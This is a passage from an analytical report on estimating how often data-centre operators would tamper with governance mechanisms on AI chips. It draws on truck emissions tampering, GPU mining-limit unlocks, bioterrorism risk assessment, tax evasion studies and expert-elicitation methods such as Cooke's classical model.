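Truck owners gain from tampering whenever they drive. A haulage firm that ignores the limits on driving hours can cut its prices, since staff make up 30% to 40% of its operating costs. Operators of governed chips will not always have such an incentive. A location check doesn't slow a chip down, so an operator who keeps the chip in a permitted location gains almost nothing by disabling the check. A usage limit that throttles the chip would slow every operator's work every day and should lead to a higher rate of tampering.

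Checks on vehicles are also rare. EU countries checked 4.7% of drivers' working days in 2021 and 2022, about half of them at the roadside, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). A pickup's diagnostic system monitors the emissions controls continually, but it gives little protection once the owner's software stops it from reporting faults. Signed reports from a chip would have the same weakness if an operator could forge them and nobody inspected the hardware.

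Most owners can tamper without knowing how to reprogram an engine, because they can buy software that does it. The 557,478 tampered trucks in EPA's total used software from just 28 companies, an average of about 20,000 trucks per company.

### When a method goes on sale

Customers have already defeated a limit on Nvidia's chips. In February 2021, Nvidia halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It wanted to leave more cards for gamers, Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. By March 16, Nvidia had accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, despite claims that nobody could hack it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

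Nvidia then put an updated limit on nearly all its RTX 30 cards. In August 2021, NiceHash, a large provider of mining software, announced a way to recover 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022, it released software that restored full speed on every limited model except two (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). Less than two weeks later, it reached 90% on those two (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*, 2022). In a post relayed by The Cryptonomist, NiceHash boasted of unlocking computing power "for millions of people worldwide". This marketing claim is about who could use the software and doesn't show how many people did.

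The sale of a method for disabling a mechanism can raise the tampering rate abruptly, even if no operator's motives change. Suppose that 10% of chip operators want to disable a mechanism, but only one in 20 of those has engineers who can do it, so the tampering rate is 0.5%. If a company then sells a method and half of the willing operators buy it, the rate rises to about 5%.

A verifier that relied on past cases would be slow to notice a rise in tampering. Suppose its prior is 0.5%, weighted as if it had seen five cases in 1,000 operator-years. In the year after a tampering method goes on sale, ten of 200 operators tamper and the verifier catches five. Its updated estimate is 10 cases in 1,200 operator-years, or about 0.8%, when the true rate that year is 5%.

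The verifier would do better to keep two tampering rates, 0.5% if no method is on sale and 5% if one is, and estimate the chance that one is on sale. If that chance is 10%, the prior is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.95%. Once the verifier confirms that a working method is available, it should raise the prior to 5%, even if it hasn't caught anyone. It can look for such methods itself, as EPA did by buying suspected defeat devices. A firmware update that blocks the method would justify lowering the prior again, but only for chips that have installed the update.

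### Are data centre operators like truck owners?

Truck owners are an imperfect guide to companies that run data centres. Truck owners number in the millions, few face an inspection, and an individual risks a fine of a few thousand dollars. The tachograph figures also come mostly from small businesses, since at least 80% of haulage firms in almost every EU country have fewer than ten employees. A data centre operator caught tampering could lose its supply of chips and its main customers, and a verifier could watch each operator closely.

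This is a good reason to expect a lower rate, but large and closely watched companies also cheat. Volkswagen, one of the world's biggest carmakers, programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions tests they would otherwise have failed. Tuna purse seiners, which are large industrial ships, had the highest rates of AIS disabling among fishing vessels. Suspected disabling hid up to 21% of their activity, although much of it may have been legal.

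The small number of operators also affects whether anyone would sell a tampering method. The smuggling estimate assumed between 500 and 5,000 foreign buyers of AI chips, far fewer than the 20,000 trucks that the average seller of delete software served. But one operator might pay to alter thousands of chips, each worth as much as a truck, so a seller could make a living from a few customers.

State estimates show roughly how much the rate can vary under the same federal law. EPA estimated that 25.6% of the relevant trucks in North Dakota had a full delete, compared with 2.7% in California. California requires regular emissions inspections for diesel pickups, which probably explains part of the difference, though owners there may also want different things from their trucks.

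### The operator-year rate

California's tampering rate is about a fifth of the national rate. Using that fraction to represent the effect of closer scrutiny gives a rough rate for data centre operators when a cheap method is on sale. Estimating the rate when no such method is on sale requires another assumption, that one in ten of the operators who would buy a method could develop their own.

| Starting point | Reduction for closer scrutiny | Rate with a cheap method for sale | Rate without one |
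|---|---|---|---|
| Tachograph offences in ordinary checks (3%) | One-fifth | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Deleted pickups (15%) | One-fifth | 3% | 0.3% |
| Deleted pickups (15%) | None | 15% | 1.5% |

The middle row gives a reasonable central estimate of 3% per operator-year when a cheap method is for sale and 0.3% when none is. The top row suits a location check that places no burden on honest operators, and the bottom row suits a usage limit that most operators resent and few inspectors enforce. Like the treaty rate, these rates already account for duration. The assumption that tampering is one-tenth as common without a method for sale has the weakest support, because none of these cases includes a rate measured before a method was on sale.

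## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: estimating from an attacker's incentives

The rates so far come from counting what companies, states and vehicle owners did. A verifier could instead predict whether an operator would tamper by estimating what it would gain and lose. Terrorism analysts have long argued about whether such predictions can work. Much of the argument concerns the first bioterrorism risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in 2006. Bioterrorist attacks were too rare to give DHS a useful base rate.

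### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

DHS wanted to rank 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the number of deaths expected from their use in an attack. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method borrowed from nuclear reactor safety. The analyst draws a tree of possible events, gives each branch a probability, and multiplies the probabilities along a path to find how likely that sequence of events is. Multiplying that probability by the number of deaths at the end of the path gives the path's contribution to the total risk.

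*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, is the main public account of the assessment. The assessment used an event tree with 17 stages. In twelve, the attackers make a choice, such as which of eight kinds of target to hit, which agent to use or how to transport it. In the other five, the defenders may intercept or detect the attack. DHS treated both the attackers' choices and the defenders' success or failure as random events with fixed probabilities.

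Experts supplied the probabilities, and most of them worked at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor. For each branch, a group of experts agreed on an expected probability and some indication of its range. Analysts turned these into a distribution, typically a beta. A computer then drew 500 sets of probabilities for each agent. The largest tree had 192,928 scenarios, and a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion.

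### An input that should be an output

The National Research Council objected mainly to asking experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice. It argued that for decisions this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If researchers discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the expected deaths from an attack with that agent would rise in the DHS model, but the probability that terrorists choose it would stay the same. A prior for chip tampering would have the same flaw if the verifier copied it from a historical rate and kept it unchanged after adding a new check.

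DHS also divided its results by an undisclosed constant, so that the average risks of all 28 agents added up to one. A defence that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any of the published rankings or risk scores. A ranking of chip operators from most to least suspicious would have a similar limitation. It could help a verifier decide whom to inspect first, but the verifier would need an absolute probability to apply Bayes' rule.

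The review also criticized the use of distributions around the probabilities and showed that they were unnecessary. If an expert thinks the chance of some choice is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the forecast is the same as if the expert had simply said 20%. This is true for a single forecast, but a verifier that expects to update its prior still needs the spread, because it determines how much weight a new case should get.

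The review also found mathematical errors. Suppose terrorists who have succeeded once have a 90% chance of succeeding each time they attack again, and they continue until someone stops them. The expected number of successful attacks is then 10, but DHS's formula gave 1.25, and the formula in a later briefing gave 91. The Council recommended against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

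The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several alternatives. Analysts could replace the random branches with decisions, so that the terrorist always picks the option with the highest expected damage. They could calculate which defences would minimise the damage from an attacker who sees them and responds, or use game theory. They could also have people play the terrorists (red teaming).

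These alternatives help a government choose between defences, but most of them don't provide a base rate. The Council told DHS to delete the stage for how often terrorists attempt an attack, which it considered a "distracting embellishment". Its decision-tree and optimisation models assume that the attacker will attack and only model how, but a verifier setting a prior needs to know how likely an operator is to tamper at all.

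DHS, which had commissioned the review, cautiously welcomed it. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to incorporate the advice that was credible and substantiated. According to DHS records, the department also consulted outside risk experts about event trees.

### Can analysts assign a probability to an enemy's choice?

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), though they thought no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. They argued that every probability describes what the analyst knows, so assigning one to a terrorist's choice is no different in principle from assigning one to an earthquake or a pump failure.

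Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Both had served on the Council's committee, so their article continues its argument and isn't an independent judgment of it. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to succeed. That leaves the middle one, so the two attacks ranked most likely have a probability of zero.

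An attacker who never sees the assessment can still defeat it by learning something the defender doesn't know. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker knows only the same probabilities as the defender, they will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

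If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they use B when it would (a 60% chance) and try A otherwise. The probability of attack A therefore rises from 0 to 40%. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while protecting partly against both saves an expected 576,000 (480,000 from B and 96,000 from A). If the attacker can investigate both options and prefers A when both would work, the probabilities become 30% for A, 42% for B and 28% for no attack.

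An operator could do similar research by buying a spare chip and testing ways to defeat its mechanism before tampering with the rest of the fleet. The operator might then know that a method works while the verifier still thinks it has only a small chance of working.

Brown and Cox show that records of past attacks can also mislead. In another invented example, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did. Yet B worked better for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. Type A looked more dangerous only because mostly elite attackers had used it. A defender who blocked A would push those attackers towards B. A verifier that knew which tampering methods had succeeded, but not who had used them, could make the same mistake.

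Brown and Cox advise listing the probabilities that are consistent with what the attacker might know, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This is reasonable for a city protecting itself against a catastrophe, but a verifier dealing with thousands of routine alarms could rarely dismiss one if it always assumed the worst plausible prior. Brown and Cox also accept that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn. They object to skipping this step and asking experts for the final probability. Their dispute with Ezell and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first appears, because both sides could accept a probability that came from a good model of the attacker's decision.

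### Adversarial risk analysis, step by step

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) describes how to build such a model by combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. Banks, like Brown and Cox, had served on the Council's committee. Standard game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, or at least that both start from the same beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) calls these assumptions unrealistic and notes that a game can have several equilibria. Adversarial risk analysis instead advises only the defender, who models the attacker's decision while allowing for uncertainty about the attacker's goals and beliefs.

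*Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, by Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, gives a simple example in which the defender first writes down the attacker's decision. An attack costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* if it succeeds, so the attacker ends up with *b* − *c* after a success, −*c* after a failure and 0 if it does nothing. An attacker who cares only about expected profit will attack if it thinks its chance of success is greater than *c*/*b*.

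Next, the defender puts a probability distribution on each unknown. In the example, the minimum chance of success that the attacker would accept follows a beta distribution with a mean of one-third. The attacker's estimate of its chance of success is uniformly distributed between 50% and 100% if the defender does nothing, and between 10% and 40% if the defender protects the target.

Finally, a computer draws a value for each unknown, checks whether this attacker would attack, and repeats this a million times. The estimated probability of an attack is the share of draws in which the attacker would attack, which is 92% without the defence and 43% with it. Unlike the DHS experts' fixed probabilities, this estimate changes when the defence changes.

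Ríos Insua and colleagues also argue that the method gives more precise estimates than asking for the attack probability directly, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They report a variance of about 0.00002 for the method, compared with 0.06 for a direct estimate by someone with almost no information. But 0.00002 is the random error expected from a simulation with 10,000 draws, and more draws would reduce it even if the assumed distributions were badly wrong. The better argument for the method is that experts may find questions about costs and benefits easier to answer, which the paper leaves for future experiments to test.

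### An operator deciding whether to tamper

The same steps work for a chip operator. Let *G* be the operator's gain if nobody detects the tampering, *L* its loss if someone does, and *p* the chance of detection as the operator sees it. An operator that cares only about expected profit tampers if:

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *G*/*L* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

Tampering is worthwhile at *p* = 0.2 if the gain is more than a quarter of the loss, but at *p* = 0.9 the gain must be more than nine times the loss.

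The verifier doesn't know *G*/*L* for each operator, so it uses a distribution. This example assumes that *G*/*L* is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logarithms. About two-thirds of operators then have a ratio between 0.02 and 0.45. The middle column of results below gives the share that would tamper, and the columns beside it use medians ten times lower and higher.

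| Detection chance as the operator sees it | Tampering pays if *G*/*L* exceeds | Median 0.01 | Median 0.1 | Median 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 13% | 67% | 98% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.6% | 27% | 82% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 7% |

In this model, raising the detection probability *p* reduces tampering by a larger factor when *p* is already high. With a median of 0.1, raising *p* from 20% to 50% cuts tampering by a factor of about four, and raising it from 50% to 90% cuts it by a factor of more than 40. Multiplying every penalty by ten has the same effect as moving one column to the left.

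Operators may disagree about the detection probability *p*, and using their average belief can underestimate how many would tamper. If half of them think the chance of detection is 20% and the other half think it is 90%, about 14% would tamper. If all of them believed the average of 55%, only about 5% would. Most of the tampering would come from operators who think they are unlikely to be caught, whatever the true detection probability is.

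A verifier that inspects more when it expects more tampering also changes *p*. In game-theoretic models of inspection, the inspection policy can determine the equilibrium rate of cheating.

### Where the gain and the penalty could come from

For an operator that wants to divert chips, the gain is roughly the extra price buyers in China would pay, minus the cost of tampering. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips were selling there for about 50% more than similar products in the United States. This premium will change with demand and export rules, so a verifier would need to keep checking it. For an operator that wants to evade a usage limit, the gain would be the rental value of the computing power the limit takes away.

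The loss is harder to estimate. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil penalty can reach twice the transaction's value. If an operator earns a 50% premium and would pay the full penalty if caught, *G*/*L* is 0.5/2, or 0.25, however many chips it diverts. Tampering is then profitable on average if the operator thinks its chance of being detected is below 20%. If the operator would also lose future business worth three times the price of the diverted chips, the ratio falls to 0.1, the median in the illustration.

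Actual penalties can be much lower than the maximum. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion in hard drives, or 27% of their value. With a 50% premium and a penalty at that rate, *G*/*L* would be about 1.8, and tampering would look profitable unless the operator thought the chance of detection was above roughly 65%. A short-lived company might pay nothing. But individuals can go to prison, and an executive who fears this may refuse a scheme that would be profitable for the company.

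The gain from tampering should also be measured against the operator's other options. If a company could earn nearly as much by legally renting chips abroad, it gains only the difference by tampering. The lognormal distribution is also a poor fit for a location check, because it assigns some gain to every operator, even those that don't want to move their chips.

### A test against tax returns

Tax evasion offers a test of this kind of model, because tax authorities have measured how much people cheat. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's 1972 paper *Income Tax Evasion* treats evasion as a gamble. In the simplest version of the model, a taxpayer who hides income gains the unpaid tax if the authority doesn't notice, and otherwise pays the tax anyway and loses a fine. The US penalty for civil tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so evasion is profitable on average if the chance of detection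 is below 57%.

Americans pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time, even though the US tax service audits fewer than 1% of individual returns. If taxpayers took that audit rate as their chance of being caught and cared only about money, nearly all of them would evade.

A Danish field experiment helps explain why. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both groups.

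The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported to the tax authority, but evasion was common on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most Danish income. For wages, the audit rate is a poor measure of *p*, because a computer can compare every return with the employer's report.

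Kleven and colleagues found that people who received a letter threatening an audit reported more income, and that the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. People who had already been audited also reported substantially more the next time. Both results support using the taxpayer's perceived chance of detection.

US estimates show a similar pattern. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that people misreported about 1% of income when employers reported it and withheld tax, and 55% when others reported little or none of it. Part of the difference may have other causes. People who want to evade tax may prefer self-employment, and employees whose tax has already been withheld have less to gain by hiding their wages.

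The tax evidence supports the model's prediction that cheating falls sharply as the perceived chance of detection rises. It gives less support to the predicted level of cheating. Americans reported 45% of the income that was subject to little or no third-party reporting, although a purely selfish calculation would have led most of them to report far less.

### Chips that report on themselves

As long as a governed chip's signing key stays secret, the operator can't easily change the chip's signed report, so the low rate of evasion on wages reported by employers is a better comparison than the rate on income that taxpayers report themselves. If the operator has extracted the key, the report is worse than an ordinary self-report, because the verifier may still trust the signature.

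Other proposed checks are self-reports by design. Fleet Intelligence customers assign their own location labels, and Huizenga's amendment would accept a trusted company's statement that it can account for its chips. A verifier should assign a higher prior to false statements of this kind than to forged signatures, because a false statement is much easier to produce. A timed ping from a landmark server is closer to third-party reporting, as long as the operator doesn't control the server.

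Data centres also leave records with companies that have no stake in where the chips are. An electricity supplier, for example, knows roughly how much power a building uses. The non-working replicas alleged in the Super Micro case would have drawn far less power than real servers, so power records might have exposed them even if an inspector accepted their labels. Such records help only if the company keeping them is independent of the operator. An operator could own the building or collude with its landlord, much as employers and workers sometimes agree to hide cash wages.

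The Danish letters suggest that a verifier could reduce tampering by telling operators about its checks, and could then lower its prior for operators it had warned or recently inspected. The exception is an operator that tampered and still passed an inspection. It has seen the check fail, so it may now think detection is less likely.

### From incentives to a yearly rate

The smuggling data allow a rough check of the illustrative model. Epoch AI's central assumption was that about 25% of smuggling is detected. If operators believed they had the same chance of being caught, the model with a median of 0.1 would predict that 21% of them divert chips. The central estimate from the smuggling cases was 1.3% a year, about a sixteenth of the model's figure. The model probably predicts too much cheating because most companies have no Chinese buyer or would refuse to smuggle at any realistic price.

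The model is more useful for predicting how the rate would change from a known starting point. If a location check raised the perceived detection chance from 25% to 50%, its predicted rate would fall from 21% to 6%. Applying the same proportional fall to the observed 1.3% gives about 0.4% per operator-year. The next table repeats the calculation for a detection chance of 90% and for other spreads of *G*/*L*.

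| Standard deviation of log *G*/*L* | Rate if operators expect 50% detection | Rate if operators expect 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00004% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The tampering rate varies by a factor of about five at 50% detection, but by more than 1,000 at 90%, because it then depends entirely on the few operators who have an enormous amount to gain or very little to lose. The model can show that strong detection should make tampering rare, but it can't be used to determine whether one operator in 2,000 or one in two million would tamper.

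These rates count every operator that would keep diverting chips despite the check. Some of these operators would keep the chips offline or bribe an inspector instead of tampering. If half of the operators counted tampered, the rate at 50% detection would be about 0.2%, the same as the central estimate from smuggling. The match is weak confirmation because both calculations start from the same 1.3%.

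## The 2005 Lugar survey: asking experts for the probability

The estimates from smuggling, treaties and emissions controls all relied on judgments about figures that no record could supply, such as the share of cheaters that inspectors miss. A verifier could instead ask experts directly how likely tampering is. Senator Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked experts how likely nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks were and published the answers in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005).

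### Who answered, and how

Lugar sent the survey to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 returned it. They included former defence secretaries, weapons inspectors and academics. Lugar chose people whose opinions he respected, left out serving administration officials, and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

One of the survey's 21 questions asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 people who answered gave an average of 29.2% and a median of 20%. One respondent put the chance at zero and four put it at 100%.

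In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalysed the results and found 13 answers between 50% and 59%, but only one in the band just below and one in the band just above. This suggests that many experts wrote exactly 50%, and some of them may have meant that they had no idea. If all 13 wrote 50%, they account for about 8 of the average's 29 percentage points. The four who wrote 100% account for another 5, so fewer than a quarter of the respondents produced almost half of the average.

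Later authors mostly ignored Lugar's warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey by mid-2023, and only 14 of them explicitly criticised its methods or results. Of the 119, 37 gave the average or median and 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. People could easily cite a published prior for chip tampering without its caveats too.

### What a decade without an attack shows

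No nuclear attack took place by 2015. The four experts who had answered 100% were wrong, but the result is weak evidence for or against the other answers. The chance of a decade without an attack was 70.8% if the true probability of an attack was 29.2%, and 99% if it was 1%. The outcome is thus only 1.4 times as likely if the probability was 1%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about nine decades without an attack.

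Booker and colleagues illustrate the same point with Bayes' rule. They treat the spread of answers as a prior distribution and update it with one attack-free decade, which lowers the average from 29.2% to 23.2%. A prior equivalent to about four earlier decades of observation would change by this amount. They stress that the calculation is only illustrative, because the survey's design makes any prior based on it questionable.

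The average ten-year estimates for the other three kinds of attack were 32.6% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a radiological "dirty bomb". According to Booker and colleagues, none of these had happened either. If all four averages were correct and the risks were independent, the chance of no attack was about 20%. Lugar noted that the risks were not independent and suggested a combined risk of as much as 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack. Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor. The four results together support that view a little better than the nuclear result alone, but outcomes with a 20% to 30% chance happen often.

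Even the count of zero depends on the wording, because the survey didn't define a "major" attack or "numerous fatalities". Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in several truck bombings in 2007, which could qualify under a loose reading.

The time period also needs to be clear. In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city in the next year was about 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. The survey's median of 20% over ten years is equivalent to 2.2% a year, so Garwin's estimate was about nine times as high.

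### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Lugar had no way to tell which of the 85 experts were good at estimating probabilities. Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, tests this skill with seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each seed question, an expert gives a low, middle and high figure, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance respectively that the true value lies below it. The figures divide the possible values into four bands with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst counts how many true values fall in each band. With *M* seed questions, *s* the share of true values in a band and *p* that band's stated probability, the test statistic is:

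2*M* × the sum over the four bands of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four bands. The statistic is about 0.89 and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. For an overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow, the counts might be 3, 2, 2 and 3, which give a statistic of 15 and a score of 0.002.

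An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score is higher for answers that concentrate probability in a small part of the possible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

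The following example combines figures from Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, with a cut-off of 0.05:

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 51% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 49% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.21 | 0.002 | 0% |

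If experts A, B and C expect tampering rates of 1%, 3% and 20%, the ordinary average is 8% and the performance-weighted average is about 2%. C would have almost no influence on the weighted average even without the cut-off.

The weights can be less reliable than they look. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between two good calibration scores, such as 0.83 and 0.39, yet the formula would give the expert with the higher score about twice the weight of the other if they were equally informative. Most of the weight can also go to very few people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. This lowered the pooled estimate of the risk of death for every patient described.

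### Do performance weights work?

The best evidence for performance weights is *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. For each study, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 wins would be 0.1%.

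Performance-weighted answers did better overall than equally weighted ones because they were more informative. On the seed questions held back for testing, they were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. A verifier who cares mainly about whether the true rate falls inside the stated range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes supporters' early tests of the method for scoring Cooke's weights with Cooke's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. The 2017 study tests the weights on different questions but still uses the formula. It also cites an earlier analysis with a simpler measure, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of predictions.

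Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one seed question at a time and tested the weights from the remaining questions on it. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later found no significant difference in 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights, and give the example of a coin. One expert thinks heads has an 80% chance and another thinks 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the forecast for the missing toss becomes 32% tails. The test always shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing result. The objection is fair, although Cooke is defending his own method.

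Experts on political violence have a discouraging record. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) re-examined a panel of 15 experts who had answered 21 questions about terrorism, insurgency and conflict in different regions and periods. All 15 had calibration scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight. The scores were this low partly because the questions were related. A worldwide surge in violence would make many answers wrong at once, so the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the scores but still left the panel poorly calibrated.

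Experts in other fields also tend to do badly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. For chip tampering, scoring might be most useful for showing that the whole panel is overconfident.

### Protocols that rely on discussion

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers and discuss their reasons. They then answer again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers. The discussion can reveal that two experts understood the question differently or that one knows a fact the others missed.

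The Sheffield Elicitation Framework also starts with private judgments. A facilitator then helps the group agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. The experts must explain their disagreements instead of having a formula average their estimates, but a senior or forceful member can sway the others. A verifier could combine the approaches by using IDEA's two rounds and scoring the experts on seed questions.

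### Why chip tampering is a hard subject for experts

People struggle to estimate very small probabilities. Hanea and Nane note that experts estimating a tiny percentage may give 0% as their low figure, which would mean a 5% chance of a negative percentage. They suggest asking for frequencies instead, such as the number of cases in 10,000. The format can matter a lot. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about the chance that AI causes human extinction, the median answer was a few percent when people gave a percentage, but below one in a million when they gave odds and saw examples of other rare events.

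Good seed questions are also scarce. Williams (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, notes that more seed questions allow better estimates of both scores. There are no known tampering rates to ask about, so most questions would have to come from related subjects such as smuggling or vehicle inspections. Skill at estimating those might not carry over to tampering.

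Experts who have read the same reports may make the same mistakes. The political scientist Matthew Bunn calculated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years. Graham Allison, who had taken part in Lugar's survey, noted in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear attack worst case reality* that this matched the survey's average exactly. But the survey had asked experts to recommend studies, and Booker and colleagues note that the recommendations included one of Bunn's earlier papers, so the match may partly reflect shared reading. Experts on chip smuggling also share a few sources, including the Epoch AI and CNAS estimates. By the effective sample size formula used for Fleet Intelligence, 20 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones.

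Many experts also have something to gain from a high or low answer. In Lugar's survey, 79% of respondents said their own country spent too little on nonproliferation, the field many of them worked in. For chips, a manufacturer that opposes mandatory tracking benefits from a low estimate of tampering, while an enforcement agency seeking a larger budget benefits from a high one.

Finally, some of the best evidence is secret. An intelligence officer may know about an operator that defeated a location check, and an Nvidia engineer may know how often integrity checks fail. If either gives an unusually high or low answer, they may not be free to explain it, so other experts can't tell whether it reflects private knowledge or a mistake.

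### Pooling five answers

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an operator tampers in a year as 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The simplest way to combine their estimates is to average the probabilities. Another is to convert each probability to odds, take the logarithm, average the five logarithms and convert the result back to a probability.

| Answers included | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
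|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.2% (1 in 45) | 0.10% (1 in 980) |
| Without the 1 in 10 | 0.28% (1 in 360) | 0.03% (1 in 3,200) |
| Without the 1 in 100,000 | 2.8% (1 in 36) | 0.32% (1 in 310) |
| Lowest answer changed to 1 in 10 million | 2.2% (1 in 45) | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |

The two methods differ by a factor of about 22 when they use all five answers. The average of probabilities depends almost entirely on the highest answer. The log-odds average gives very low answers much more influence, so an expert who carelessly adds two zeros to "1 in 100,000" cuts the resulting estimate by more than half. The log-odds method also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, because those answers have infinite log-odds. An analyst could not apply it to Lugar's nuclear question without changing five of the responses.

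The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five is right, and each is equally likely to be, the rules of probability give a 2.2% probability of tampering. If all five have seen roughly the same evidence, and their estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, 0.10% is the better estimate.

The evidence for averaging log-odds is mixed. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a method based on log-odds worked well for forecasts of political events, but few of those events had probabilities near 1 in 1,000. Colson and Cooke warn that geometric averaging, a close relative of log-odds averaging, concentrates probability where experts agree. They cite Bamber and colleagues, who found that a slightly more extreme method produced poorly calibrated ranges in 18 of 33 studies. Those results concern ranges for uncertain quantities, so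 they apply only loosely to a single probability.

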